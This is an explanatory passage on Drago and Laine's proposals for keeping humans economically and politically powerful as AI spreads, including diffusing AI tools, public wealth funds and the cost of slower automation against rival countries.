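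The second part is to diffuse AI, so that people keep earning money with it. Drago and Laine favour tools that make workers more productive over agents that replace them. They also favour models that small businesses can train on their own local knowledge. Later, each person would have an AI agent that understood their judgement and taste and earned income for them. Drago and Laine also want governments to ban AI systems from owning assets or sitting on company boards.

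They hope that people will remain economically useful for at least a few years, long enough to acquire wealth and a stake in AI. That period looks shorter now than it did when they wrote in April 2025, because AI agents have improved quickly. It is also unclear why anyone would hire one person's agent if a large company could offer thousands of equally good copies. People would also need to own something scarce, such as useful data, land or shares.

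The third part is to democratise institutions by reforming campaign finance, fighting corruption and speeding up courts and legislatures. Drago and Laine also suggest a public fund that owns stakes in highly automated companies and has to pay citizens a fixed percentage. But they admit that "institutional solutions alone won't be stable". Diffusion is meant to keep people economically useful while governments build institutions to protect them afterwards. Alaska's experience suggests that the fund's payment rule would come under pressure even while people were still useful.

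Governments have tried many parts of this programme separately, including public funds, sewage monitoring and limits on campaign spending, but none has tried the whole programme.

### Would a country that protected its people fall behind?

Countries that slow automation could become poorer and weaker than their rivals. Drago and Laine take this risk seriously, and cite research by MacInnes and colleagues on how military competition has shaped societies. Bronze was scarce, so the battlefield was dominated by the small elite who could have bronze weapons. Iron later let states arm large numbers of ordinary men, and power spread more widely. Rulers who preferred a less effective way of arming their people risked defeat.

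The cost of slowing down depends on how fast AI makes economies grow. If two economies start at the same size and one grows by 3% a year while the other grows by 2.5%, the second is about 9% smaller after 20 years. If AI raised those rates to 20% and 15%, the second would be about 35% smaller after ten years. A rule that costs little today could therefore become hard to defend.

Drago and Laine reply that people can choose which technologies to develop, and should choose ones that keep humans useful. That works only while those technologies remain competitive, and Drago and Laine concede that AI agents may win in the long run. A better reply is that many of these policies need not slow automation much. A port that replaces its dockworkers can be just as efficient if the workers own a third of it. Bans on machines and requirements to keep people in particular jobs would cost the most.

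That gives countries a reason to require human decisions mainly where refusal matters most, such as in the police and the army. Even there, a country might fear that a rival's automated forces would react faster. It could let machines shoot down incoming missiles without human approval but still require many people's consent to use force against its own citizens. Foreign competition gives it much less reason to automate force at home.
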